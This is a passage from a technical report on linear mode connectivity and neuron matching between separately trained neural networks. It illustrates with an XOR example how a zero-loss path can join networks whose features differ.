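Another option is to accept that an explanation may not be unique and ask only that it predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues mention this option and compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic entities but identical predictions. This is reasonable for many practical purposes. But if an explanation is only a useful tool, finding that it fits ten networks shows that it works on all ten, not that they share an internal organisation.

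### Low-loss paths between networks

A different approach ignores the parts and asks where trained networks lie in weight space, in which each point is a complete set of weights. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that separately trained networks lie in a single low-loss region once their neurons are in matching order. If so, the loss should stay low all along the straight line between them. For networks with weights A and B and a loss L, the barrier is

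maximum over λ from 0 to 1 of L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)]

A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two networks does worse than the average of the originals.

The two XOR networks from the start of the report fail this test. Averaging their weights with the neurons in the order given produces the outputs 0, −0.25, 1 and 0.75 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Swapping one network's neurons before averaging only moves the larger error from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The mean squared error is 0.53 either way, which is worse than always outputting 0.5.

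Larger networks can do much better. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (*Git Re-Basin*, 2022) developed three ways of matching neurons and found zero-barrier lines between ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They also gave a counterexample to the idea that there is always just one region. According to *BUMP* (2026), their result held only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work extended it to networks with other kinds of normalisation or none. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that the barriers shrink as networks get wider and grow as they get deeper.

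Reordering neurons often leaves a barrier between separately trained transformers. Theus and colleagues removed most or all of it for GPT-2 models and vision transformers by also allowing changes such as a rotation of the residual stream. It is less clear how much matching contributes in very wide networks. Brown and colleagues found that such networks tolerate averaging even without matching, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines the same question.

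If separate runs do end in one region, with no barrier of higher loss between the solutions that different seeds reach, that supports the idea that something other than chance determines where training ends. But the lack of a barrier also counts against stability, because a network could drift across the region under further training without its loss rising.

Neither point reveals which features the networks have. To see why, take an XOR network with four hidden neurons. Let the first two be run 1's neurons and give the other two weights of zero. The network can then change in three stages:

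| Stage | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Input weights grow to those of run 2, output weights stay at zero | XOR |
| 2 | Output weights shrink to zero | Output weights grow to those of run 2 | XOR |
| 3 | Input weights shrink to zero | Unchanged | XOR |

In the second stage, the output is (1 − t) × XOR + t × XOR, which is XOR for every t from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore zero along the whole path, although the networks at its two ends share no active neurons and use different algorithms. Wide networks have plenty of spare neurons for such changes.

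Entezari and colleagues' conjecture is stricter because it requires a single straight line. Here, a straight line would halve the output at its midpoint. Even if the loss stayed low along the whole line, that would not show that the features match. Checking this also requires looking at the activations. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2023 study that did so by relating the hidden representations of the mixed network to those of the two originals.
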